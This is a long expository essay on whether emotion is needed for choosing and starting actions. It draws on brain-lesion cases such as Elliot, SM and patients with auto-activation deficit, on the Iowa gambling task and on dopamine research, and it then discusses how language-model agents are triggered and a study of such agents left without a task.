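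Damasio concludes that Elliot's thinking went wrong at or near the point of choosing. Only the task about the drug required him to choose what someone should do. The tasks also ended with his answer, whereas in real life other people respond to a choice and the situation changes.

Other patients with ventromedial damage seem to have trouble at an earlier stage. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe an experiment in which such patients came up with fewer valid solutions to everyday difficulties, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill. These patients may also misread other people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 of them with nine patients whose damage was higher and further to the side, and with 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse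 than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone who can't tell that a business partner is uneasy may make a bad decision even if his ability to weigh options is intact.

### What the popular version gets wrong

Elliot was detached but still had some feelings, although people often say that he felt nothing and so could not choose at all. He described the collapse of his life so calmly that Damasio, listening, thought he was suffering more than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. But he was quietly funny, had occasional brief flashes of anger, and wanted to win when he played a gambling game in the laboratory.

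He also made many choices, including a marriage and several business ventures. He mostly chose badly, and he sometimes got stuck on small matters like how to sort the documents.

Another of Damasio's patients, who is unnamed, is a better example of indecision. Damasio offered this man two dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and left. The man Sutskever described, who took hours to choose his socks, sounds more like this patient than like Elliot.

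The same patient had driven to the laboratory on icy roads the day before. He saw a woman ahead of him skid, brake in panic and end up in a ditch, and then drove calmly over the same patch of ice. His lack of alarm helped him on the road, though it may also have been why he spent half an hour with the calendar.

According to Schneider and Koenigs, patients with this kind of damage tend to show less guilt, empathy and embarrassment but more anger and frustration, so they don't simply have less emotion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, though one would expect someone coolly maximising his winnings to accept them. Studies of their moods have had conflicting results. In one, patients reported that their negative feelings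 had become much weaker. In another, they responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and were generally more negative than other people.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio thinks Elliot lost a particular way of using emotion. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis* (*soma* is Greek for "body"), bodily responses that people learn from past outcomes help them choose. The process has four steps:

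1. *Past outcome.* A person chooses an option, and it turns out well or badly.
2. *Bodily response.* The outcome changes the state of her body, perhaps by making her stomach lurch. Her brain, and especially her prefrontal cortex, links that bodily state to the option.
3. *Marker.* When she considers a similar option later, her brain brings the bodily state back. An unpleasant state acts as an alarm, and a pleasant one as an incentive.
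4. *Narrowed choice.* She drops some options immediately, pays more attention to others, and reasons about those that are left.

Suppose Leila is choosing between 12 flats and once spent a sleepless year living on a busy road. A slight sinking feeling leads her to rule out the nine flats on busy roads before she has thought about rent. Comparing every pair of flats would take 66 comparisons for all 12, but only three for the three that remain.

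Damasio allows that a marker can work without Leila noticing it. The brain may also simulate the body's response instead of triggering it, using what he calls an "as if" loop. He doesn't think markers are enough for a good decision, and he accepts that they can mislead. For example, driving is more dangerous than flying, but many people are more afraid of flying because the thought of a plane crash is so vivid.

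His argument comes close to premise 3 of the common argument. He reasons that a person needs criteria to rank possibilities, and that somatic markers provide those criteria because they express the preferences she was born with or has acquired. The last step may be true of people, but ranking doesn't always require somatic markers, since Dörner's Psi program ranks needs without having a body.

Damasio and the psychophysiologist Daniel Tranel began testing the hypothesis by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Patients with frontal damage responded normally to a sudden noise but not to disturbing pictures, which produced strong responses in healthy people and in patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Damasio describes the condition of the patients with frontal damage as knowing without feeling, since they could still describe the pictures afterwards and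 say which were sad or frightening.

### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, then a postdoctoral researcher in Damasio's laboratory, designed a card game to study how people make decisions, which their responses to pictures don't show. The game became known as the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. Nobody tells the player which decks are better, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

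| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on each card but lose money in the long run. *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara et al., 1994) found that healthy people tried all four decks and gradually came to prefer C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage preferred A and B. Damasio reports that the patients ran out of money about halfway through and had to borrow more. Elliot described himself as cautious and knew by the end which decks were bad, yet he played the same way when he repeated the game months later.

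The patients reacted to losses. They avoided a deck just after it had cost them money, as healthy players did, but then they went back to it. Damasio calls this "myopia for the future". Elliot and other patients did about as well as healthy people in a reversed game, in which every card brought a loss and some also brought a reward, so Damasio concluded that they were not just insensitive to punishment. But Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) later found that patients chose badly in a reversed game too, because they preferred decks with small immediate losses and even smaller rewards later. That result fits myopia better than the earlier one does.

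The most famous result comes from *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara and colleagues, 1997). The researchers measured the skin conductance of ten healthy players and six patients, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what each player knew and felt about it. After about ten cards, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they took a card from A or B, although they could not yet say that anything was wrong with those decks. By about card 50 they had a hunch, and by about card 80 seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three still chose well.

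None of the patients developed the advance response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. On the face of it, a bodily signal guided the healthy players before they knew what to do, and without that signal, knowing which decks were bad was not enough for the patients to choose well.

### What did the players know?

In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that Bechara's open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew, so they asked players to rate each deck and estimate its average win or loss. Players identified the better decks in their answers more reliably than they chose them. When players did choose well, they nearly always reported enough about the decks to explain their choices, so there was no need to suppose that an unconscious signal had guided them.

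In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the hypothesis doesn't require markers to be unconscious. Emotion might help people act on what they consciously know, and the patients who understood the game but still chose badly seemed to lack this help. Damasio had also doubted in his book that the process is either fully conscious or fully unconscious. But their reply meant giving up the most surprising claim from 1997, that players make good choices before they know which ones are good. Healthy players in Maia and McClelland's study also sometimes chose badly when they knew better.

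Detailed questions can also make people think harder about the decks. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) asked players to bet on each card they picked. Players began to choose the good decks well before they bet heavily on them, but the delay was shorter if they had also answered detailed questions like Maia and McClelland's. Perhaps the questions made players aware of knowledge they had been using unconsciously. Or perhaps players had known all along which decks were better but bet cautiously until they had thought it through.

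### Other explanations of the bad choices

In the original game, deck B has no loss until the ninth card. Eight cards from B win $800, while eight from D win only $400, so a player has good reason to prefer B at first. To do well later, she has to give up that preference. Psychologists call this *reversal learning*.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2003) found that patients with ventromedial damage were bad at reversal learning in a much simpler card game. In a 2005 study, they rearranged the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people in this version. Patients with damage to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes did badly in both versions, probably for other reasons.

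This result is hard for Damasio to explain because the rearranged game was still uncertain and still required players to learn from delayed losses. If the patients lacked the markers needed for that, they should have failed again. His group replied that giving up an old preference might itself depend on an emotional stop signal. That is possible, but the signal would then have a narrower role than helping people take account of the future.

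Reversal learning doesn't explain everything either. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage also had trouble learning which of two decks won more often, before any reversal. Some were inconsistent about which foods, colours or famous people they preferred, even though no payoffs changed. In another experiment, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, so they may have trouble working out what an option is worth to them now. In at least one study, however, patients rated and chose things consistently.

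The skin responses may not be warnings. Wins and losses are bigger in the bad decks, A and B, so healthy players might sweat because more is at stake. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, and players then responded more strongly before choosing the good decks. Damasio's group answered that these responses could be positive markers. But skin conductance doesn't distinguish pleasant anticipation from unpleasant, so either result fits the hypothesis if a rise can count as an alarm before a bad deck and an incentive before a good one.

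In *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2006), Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the evidence and concluded that the idea was attractive but needed better support. They pointed out that apathy, poor working memory or a taste for risk could also produce bad scores, and that some healthy people play as badly as the patients. They also discussed patients whose brains get less information than usual from the body. Those with spinal cord injuries have done about as well in the game as healthy people, and so have those with pure autonomic failure, in whom the nerves that control heart rate and sweating no longer work properly.

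Damasio can explain these results with the "as if" loop, because a brain that simulates a bodily response doesn't need the real one. However, the more the hypothesis relies on this loop, the less it has to do with the body, and the harder it is to say what evidence would count against it.

Later researchers have also questioned how well the game measures individual decision making. Steingroever and colleagues (2013) reviewed results from healthy players and found that many preferred the decks with infrequent losses, B and D, even though B is a bad deck. Schmitz and colleagues (2020) raised doubts about whether the game gives reliable scores at all. The findings about patients are more secure. Schneider and Koenigs cite several replications, as well as studies in which patients' performance stayed poor over time. In a study of 344 people with brain damage, bad scores in the game were most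 closely associated with ventromedial damage, while problems with planning and control were associated with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes. Ventromedial damage probably does make people worse at the game, but it is unclear how much of this is due to emotion.

### The woman without fear

A woman known as SM has lost one emotion more clearly than Elliot did. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein et al., 2011) describes how researchers tried to frighten her with horror films, a haunted house and an exotic pet shop. She had told them she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one for more than three minutes and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones. In the haunted house she laughed at the actors who jumped out at her. She reported hardly any fear throughout, although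 films could still make her feel disgusted, sad or happy.

A man once held a knife to her throat near a park at night. After he let her go, she walked home, and she passed the same park the next day. Feinstein and colleagues think she has been in so many dangerous situations partly because nothing makes her avoid them. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, so some danger was probably unavoidable, but a frightened person would have been more likely to take another route.

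SM knows that a knife can kill her, much as Elliot knew which decks were bad. Part of her difficulty may be that she doesn't look for danger in the right places. Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she had trouble recognising fear in photographs of faces because she didn't look at the eyes. She recognised it normally when they told her to look there, but she didn't keep doing so on her own. Losing her amygdala affected what she paid attention to as well as what she felt.

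Even SM panicked when Feinstein and colleagues (2013) asked her to inhale a gas mixture containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. Two other patients with similar damage also panicked, but only three of 12 healthy volunteers did. Air hunger, which Solms and colleagues use as their main example, can evidently terrify people without an amygdala.

SM's life is good evidence that fear helps people keep away from danger, but it gives little reason to think that people without fear have no priorities. Her opinions about what to do in the pet shop were bad, but she did have them, and she has brought up three children.

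### Errands on a shopping street

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man*, studied three people with frontal-lobe injuries who reasoned well in ordinary tests but managed everyday life badly. The researchers sent each person to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, being at a certain place at a certain time, and finding out the previous day's exchange rate. Participants had to spend as little as possible and follow a few rules, such as not entering a shop without buying something.

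None of these errands is difficult on its own, but fitting them together is, for instance breaking off a search for the exchange rate in time for the appointment. The patients worked inefficiently and broke more rules than healthy people did. In an indoor test, they had 15 minutes to do some of each of six simple tasks, and tended to spend too long on some and neglect others. They started tasks on their own, unlike patients who hardly start anything without a prompt.

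Shallice and Burgess explained the failures using their own concept of a marker. They proposed that someone who plans to post a letter on the way home sets up a mental marker, so that seeing a postbox interrupts her walk. If she doesn't set up the marker, or the postbox fails to trigger it, she walks past without posting the letter. Damasio notes the resemblance to somatic markers and suggests that the same bodily signals may underlie both. But Shallice and Burgess's explanation doesn't require a marker to involve the body or emotion, and a phone that beeps when its owner passes a postbox would serve the same purpose.

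The three patients' injuries extended beyond the ventromedial region, but according to Schneider and Koenigs, later researchers gave the errands test to more patients and found the difficulty specifically in those with ventromedial damage. The three patients may therefore have lost the same function as Elliot, who spent a day reading one document. That function could be emotional, or it could be the ability to keep a larger plan in mind while working on part of it.

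### Two abilities lost together

Damasio had studied 12 patients with damage like Elliot's by the time he wrote his book. All of them made bad decisions and had flat emotions, although their memory, attention, intelligence and language seemed intact. He took this combination as a sign that feeling is part of reasoning.

Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, thinks this reasoning has an obvious flaw. Two abilities can depend on the same mechanism without either depending on the other. For example, a blown fuse can turn off both the lights and the fridge, even though the fridge doesn't need the lights to run.

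Damasio partly answers this, because he also describes patients in whom damage outside the prefrontal cortex, for example in areas that map the body, impaired both emotion and decisions. If the two abilities merely happened to share one patch of tissue, damage elsewhere should be less likely to affect both. But they could share a whole network, and damage anywhere in it could then impair both, even if decisions didn't depend on emotion.

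Stronger evidence would come from people who had lost one ability and kept the other. The patients with autonomic failure come close, since their bodily responses are weak but they play the gambling game normally. Schneider and Koenigs also describe patients with ventromedial damage who felt normal regret after losing a gamble. Neither group settles the matter, because people with autonomic failure still have emotions, and normal regret in one experiment doesn't show that a patient's emotions are normal elsewhere.

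Sloman also complains that people use "emotion" too loosely. If the word covers every preference, then choosing trivially requires emotion, because choosing between options requires preferring one. If it means a state in which one process disrupts another, such as the panic of the driver on the ice, emotion often makes decisions worse. Elliot's trouble could lie in his preferences, for example if he could no longer keep track of how much each option mattered to him. That would be a serious loss whether or not preferences have to be felt.

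The cases show that intelligence and knowledge are not enough for human decision making, since Elliot had both and still could not run his life. They also partly support the claim that people need emotion to make decisions. But they don't support Marsh's inference from Elliot to machines, because machines may not choose the way people do.

Researchers could test whether the patients need a feeling or only the information it carries by having a light flash whenever a player reached for a deck that had lost money overall. If patients with ventromedial damage then chose well, a signal without feeling would have replaced the marker. A result from a different task suggests that this might work. Like SM, these patients tend not to look at people's eyes, and Schneider and Koenigs report that they recognise emotions in faces better when told to look there.

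## What starts action when nobody asks for it

Elliot sometimes needed prompting, but he did plenty of things on his own. Other people with brain damage hardly start anything. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes a man, DN, who shaved or changed his clothes only when his wife told him to. If she was out, he usually left his ten-year-old son to make the meal. Most patients like this can explain in detail what needs doing but never begin.

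According to the common argument, such people have stopped wanting things because they have stopped feeling anything. If that is right, a machine without feelings might be just as inert unless somebody kept telling it what to do.

### People who wait for a prompt

In the early 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues began to describe an extreme form of this condition. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported on three people who became very inert after toxins damaged their brains. They had normal intelligence and few or no problems with movement, and they became active when somebody stimulated them. Neurologists now often call the condition *auto-activation deficit*. In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) add that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is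 stimulating them.

The damage usually affects both sides of the basal ganglia, groups of neurons deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. Such damage doesn't always cause a loss of initiative. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, found abulia, a similar condition, in 28% of cases of damage to the caudate nucleus, one part of the basal ganglia.

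*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, mainly in the caudate nucleus on both sides, he lost nearly all his initiative and didn't regain it in more than seven years of follow-up. He sat in silence opposite his neurologist until he was asked a question, then answered briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he hadn't been thinking about anything.

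A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. When he was given a meal, he seemed equally satisfied whether or not he used to like the dish. Habib also recounts the case of a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning, whose parents left her on a bench in their village square to rest before she came home. She was still there after sunset. Another time she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she didn't follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved.

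It is hard to know how much these patients notice. The woman on the beach may have felt her skin burning and stayed where she was, or she may have barely noticed the heat. People with a related condition called adynamia provide clearer evidence that someone can know what to do and still not start. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, they often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin.

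Marsh compared an unfeeling machine to people so depressed that they stay in bed. Habib's patients fit her description better than Elliot does, since they seem indifferent to almost everything. They aren't sad, though, and they don't brood as depressed people do.

But the professor is also a difficult case for Marsh. He said he did things "just because I ought to", without any enthusiasm, and that he had no appetite and ate only on principle. In this respect he resembles Chalmers's Vulcans, who act on judgments about what matters. He still did some of his teaching as a routine and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. But he had to force himself to get up, and he had formed his habits while his feelings were normal, so his case is weak evidence that someone could live a whole life from a sense of duty alone. Still, if his account was accurate, a principle can get someone with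 no appetite to eat.

### Is the emotion missing, or its effect on action?

In Habib's model, one circuit through the basal ganglia turns the emotional value of things into a push to act, and it drives two other circuits, which control movement and thought. Damage to the emotional circuit would therefore stop a person from moving and thinking spontaneously, even though the other two still work when somebody prompts them. Laplane preferred to explain this inertia as the basal ganglia failing to activate the frontal cortex. In brain scans of seven patients, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues found that the front part of the frontal lobes used less energy than other regions.

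The patients' lack of emotion doesn't settle whether starting an action requires emotion, because it may be another result of the same fault. According to *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome*, apathy can result from an inability to link emotional signals to behaviour, from difficulty in making plans, or from a failure to start thoughts and actions, which is the most severe form. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed this division in 2006. The failure to start affects emotional responses as well as thinking, so the professor's feelings may have failed to start just as his conversations did. Habib allows that a patient whose face and voice show little emotion may still feel some.

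*Disconnecting force from money* tested where the fault lies by comparing 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In the other, participants could win money, and the amount depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance as a sign of emotional response to the money.

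The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only the people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the amount at stake. The researchers concluded that the other group's damage had disconnected action from the emotional evaluation of rewards. If so, that group still responded emotionally to the money, but the response wasn't enough to make them try harder.

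This is a serious problem for the idea that these patients are inert simply because they have lost their emotions. However, people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic themselves, so a response like theirs may not be normal. Sweating also shows only that the money affected the patients' bodies, not that they felt excited.

### Recovery and treatment

The ability to start actions and the ability to plan them can also recover separately. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a coma, he didn't speak or do anything unless somebody stimulated him. He said he had no feelings but might have some if something exceptionally intense happened.

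LD largely regained his initiative between 15 months and three years after the overdose, but his planning remained poor. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and at three years he was choosing films to watch, going shopping and having dreams again. His other abilities changed much less. He scored 99 and then 92 on a reasoning test with an average score of 100. On a card-sorting test, he worked out two rules and then three, compared with about five for healthy people. He still relied on others to organise anything complicated. However, he is only one patient, and his injury was widespread.

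Doctors gave LD four drugs in the first 15 months. One eased his involuntary muscle contractions, but none made him more active, not even levodopa, which the brain converts into the chemical messenger dopamine. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes more successful treatment of a patient whose eye movements in two decision tasks showed little response to reward. Levodopa partly restored the response, and a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked better. The patient also became less apathetic. Doctors have reported lasting improvement with drugs of this kind in another six patients with apathy, five of whom had auto-activation deficit. This is a small number of patients, and LD's later recovery shows that some improve without an effective drug. But most long-term studies have found little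 recovery, so time probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Mice that stop eating

Experiments on animals show more directly what a lack of dopamine does. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. They switched off the gene for an enzyme needed to make it, then restored the enzyme in the cells that use it to make noradrenaline, a related chemical. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped feeding. Within minutes of a levodopa injection, they were more active than ordinary mice and ate more. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, reports that untreated mice starve by the age of four weeks and a daily dose restores activity and feeding for about ten hours.

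The bodies of mice without dopamine still detect a shortage of energy, but this doesn't get the mice to eat. In *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), researchers gave them insulin or another substance that deprives cells of glucose. Their bodies automatically adjusted their blood sugar in roughly the normal way, but they didn't respond by eating, as ordinary mice did.

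Some of the starvation in these mice may come from trouble with the movements of eating and not from a failure to start, so the common description of them as starving beside food they could easily swallow is a little too simple. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, a later study, followed such mice for up to 72 hours after their last dose of levodopa. They started feeding about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long at it. They could swallow a soft gel, but they had difficulty with hard pellets and ate less overall. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

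### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge's group removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains. The rats no longer made any effort to eat, but they reacted to sweet tastes as positively as before. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) explains that rats and human babies react to tastes in similar ways, for example by licking their lips at sweet ones and gaping at bitter ones. When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate much more but showed no extra sign of enjoying it. These results contradicted a view that Berridge had shared with many neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure and an animal without it would stop eating because food no longer tasted good.

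Berridge and Terry Robinson call the process that dopamine controls *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks. It makes a reward, or a cue for one, attract an animal and move it to act. They call the pleasure of the reward "liking". Later studies found a similar separation in people. Drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. Conversely, at least 15% of people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, without seeming to get more pleasure from them.

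The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is more doubtful about the separation. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls it "apparent" and argues that the same specification of a goal produces both the effort to get a reward and the emotion on receiving it. This would be an efficient way for both to evolve. But two processes with the same source can still fail separately, as they seem to have done in Berridge's rats.

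Wanting could be completely separate from pleasure and still be felt, as an intense, unpleasant craving is. Berridge gives more direct evidence that wanting can be unfelt. Under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine worked for doses too weak for them to feel, and chose those doses over salt water. In another experiment, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who saw neutral faces, and those who saw angry faces poured and drank less. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change.

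These experiments show that a reaction a person doesn't feel can change how much they want a drink. But the participants were already thirsty and presumably felt it, so the experiments don't show that a person could want a drink without feeling anything. Berridge also describes the unnoticed reactions as affective, because they were positive or negative. If he is right, Marsh could still claim that wanting is emotional, but not that it is always an experience. Her argument about machines depends on the second claim, because the argument rules out anything that can't generate the experience of wanting.

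The word "wanting" also covers both deciding that something would be best and being drawn to it by incentive salience, and a person can have one without the other. Someone with a gambling compulsion may have decided that it would be best to stop and still be drawn to gamble. People with adynamia have the opposite difficulty, because they know what they want to do but don't begin. On the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, it isn't clear that they want to do it at all. The professor's behaviour at lunch suggests that a principle can sometimes start action in place of incentive salience, though perhaps not very well.

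### What starts a program

A language model produces text when a program sends it text, and does nothing between these calls. For it to act without a request from a user, some other piece of software has to call it. There are several common ways to arrange this:

- *A timer* calls the model at fixed times, for example every half hour, with an instruction such as "check the inbox and deal with anything urgent".
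- *An event trigger* calls the model when something happens, such as the arrival of an email or a temperature reading above 30 °C.
- *A loop* calls the model again as soon as it has finished, usually with a record of what it has done so far, until some condition tells the loop to stop.

The choice between a loop, a timer and a trigger affects which problems an agent can catch. Suppose an agent looks after a holiday home, and each call takes ten seconds and costs two cents. A loop that runs all day makes 8,640 calls and costs $172.80. A half-hourly timer makes 48 calls and costs 96 cents, but a burst pipe could flood the kitchen for nearly 30 minutes before the agent checks. A trigger on a leak sensor starts the agent almost immediately and costs nothing on days without a leak. But if a window blows open and nobody has installed a sensor for that, the agent doesn't start. Many systems therefore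 combine a trigger for known emergencies with a timer for everything else.

None of these mechanisms needs a feeling. In both models and people, what starts an activity is separate from where its goal came from. A person sets most timers to serve their own wishes, and so is still starting the action, but a model with access to a scheduler can also set the time of its own next call. People don't choose all their own triggers either. They didn't design the body clock that wakes them or the full bladder that gets them out of bed.

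### Language models with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what six models do when a loop keeps calling them but nobody gives them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, the loop gave the model its instructions and the history of the run, and the model did some work and finished with a note to itself. The model could store and search its own notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start a conversation. It couldn't run code or do anything else in the outside world.

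None of the models stayed idle. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In some, the model set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In others, it devised experiments on its own behaviour. In the rest, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
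| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 chose to study how ants find food, though nobody had mentioned ants. Some computer programs imitate ants by marking good routes with a virtual scent, and o3 proposed a negative scent to mark bad ones. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote code for a test. It couldn't run the code, but it found four mistakes by reasoning through it.

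In another run, Gemini predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator. The cycle began instead with Gemini reading its own notes, and Gemini then wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so. This is weak evidence that a feeling started anything, because the loop started the cycle and a model trained on human writing has learned how people explain their actions. Szeider also thinks the patterns probably come from training and does not claim that the models are conscious.

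### Did the prompt supply the purpose?

The instructions included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but they also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore". They did not include the option of doing nothing. Each cycle ended with a template for the model to reflect and plan. A person given these instructions would reasonably conclude that she was supposed to explore something.

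The instructions may also have encouraged the models to write about themselves, because they described the models' unusual situation in some detail, including its cycles and stored memories. The operator's replies also had an influence. In the run where Gemini tested its predictions, the operator told it that the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, and Gemini chose emergence as its first topic. Claude Opus 4.1 moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of its comparisons.

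The objection is right that something prompted Szeider's agents to explore. It explains much less well what they explored, because all six models got the same instructions and did different things. The operator is also very unlikely to have given o3 its projects, since o3 sent the operator less than one message per run on average. Training is the most likely source of the differences between models, though their settings also varied slightly.

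The consistency of some models across their runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider ran each model only three times and set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs similar. Sorting the runs into categories also took some judgment. Szeider counted one Grok run as a project, but notes that it had philosophical undertones.

Researchers could test the objection that the prompt supplied o3's purpose by changing the instructions. One version could omit the instruction to explore and tell the model that it may stop at any time. Another could explain only how to use the tools. If o3 still studied ants, the objection would be much harder to defend. If it stopped after one line, the original result would mostly show how models follow an instruction to keep busy.

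### Comparing the patient and the program

A language model between calls is a little like the professor in his chair. Both do little until somebody asks a question, and can then give a sensible answer. The professor's case supports the idea that solving a problem and starting to solve it are separate abilities, since he had largely kept the first and lost the second.

Szeider's agents kept working for ten cycles with no task, but this doesn't show that they do better than the patients, because the loop called them every time with the same instructions to explore. A fairer comparison would be with a patient whose nurse came back every few minutes and told him to think of something interesting to do. Some patients might manage quite well under those conditions. Others might not. Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails, and that activity started by a prompt often stops when the prompting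 does. He quotes a report on a former travelling salesman who got dressed when somebody encouraged him to, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

The patients also differ from a model in large ways. The professor was awake, breathing and able to say afterwards that his mind had been empty, whereas a model does no computation between calls. Some patients also do a few things without a prompt. One of Laplane's patients had to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine, so something in his brain was still starting mental activity, though not useful activity. The patients have also lost a working system that nobody fully understands, while a programmer can add a loop to a model in a few lines of code.

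The patients therefore can't show what a machine needs to start. Even if a lack of feeling made all of them inert, a timer could still start a program that feels nothing. A timer might help some of the patients too. The police officer ate when a meal was in front of him, so an alarm at noon with a reminder to go to the kitchen might get him there.

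## Where an artificial agent's goals come from

A timer can start a program, but it doesn't give the program a goal. MIDCA, the program that controlled the mine-clearing vehicle, set itself the goal of clearing an unexpected mine, but only because people had already told it to clear the ships' lane. Someone who thinks machines will always need human direction can argue that every goal a machine sets itself similarly derives from a goal people gave it.

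The general argument is a *regress*, in which each answer raises the same question again:

1. An agent that chooses a goal needs some standard for choosing it.
2. Either the agent chose that standard, or it got the standard some other way.
3. If it chose the standard, it needed an earlier standard to do so.
4. No agent has made an endless series of choices.
5. So every agent that chooses goals has at least one standard it did not choose.

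Suppose a gardening robot is digging a trench to plant beans, and planting beans to feed the household, which is what its manufacturer built it to do. Similarly, a student might be revising for an exam to become a nurse, and want to become a nurse to help people. She may have no further reason for wanting to help people, and she didn't choose that concern either.

The argument looks sound, but it doesn't show that humans must supply a machine's goals. The unchosen standard could come from something other than a person, and none of the five steps requires the agent to feel anything about it.

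### Beliefs from the world, desires from desires

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, apply this kind of argument to machines. They hold that an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself through learning, but can acquire new desires only by deriving them from existing ones or through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

Their reason is that learning needs something to reinforce it. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and confirm or correct her belief, but nothing she sees there can show her that she should want rain. She will come to want it only if it is connected to something else she wants, such as healthy tomatoes.

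Jebari and Lundborg use "desire" in the thin sense and say that a desire need not involve any sensation. Their argument therefore doesn't connect goals with emotion, though it might still support the view that machines depend on people.

Jebari and Lundborg also claim that a machine with narrow desires can't acquire broad ones by improving itself. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, once the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero desires only to reach winning positions on a digital board. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it might try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg think AlphaZero will never develop this broader desire, however good at chess it becomes, because an unproductive desire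 can't give rise to a more productive one.

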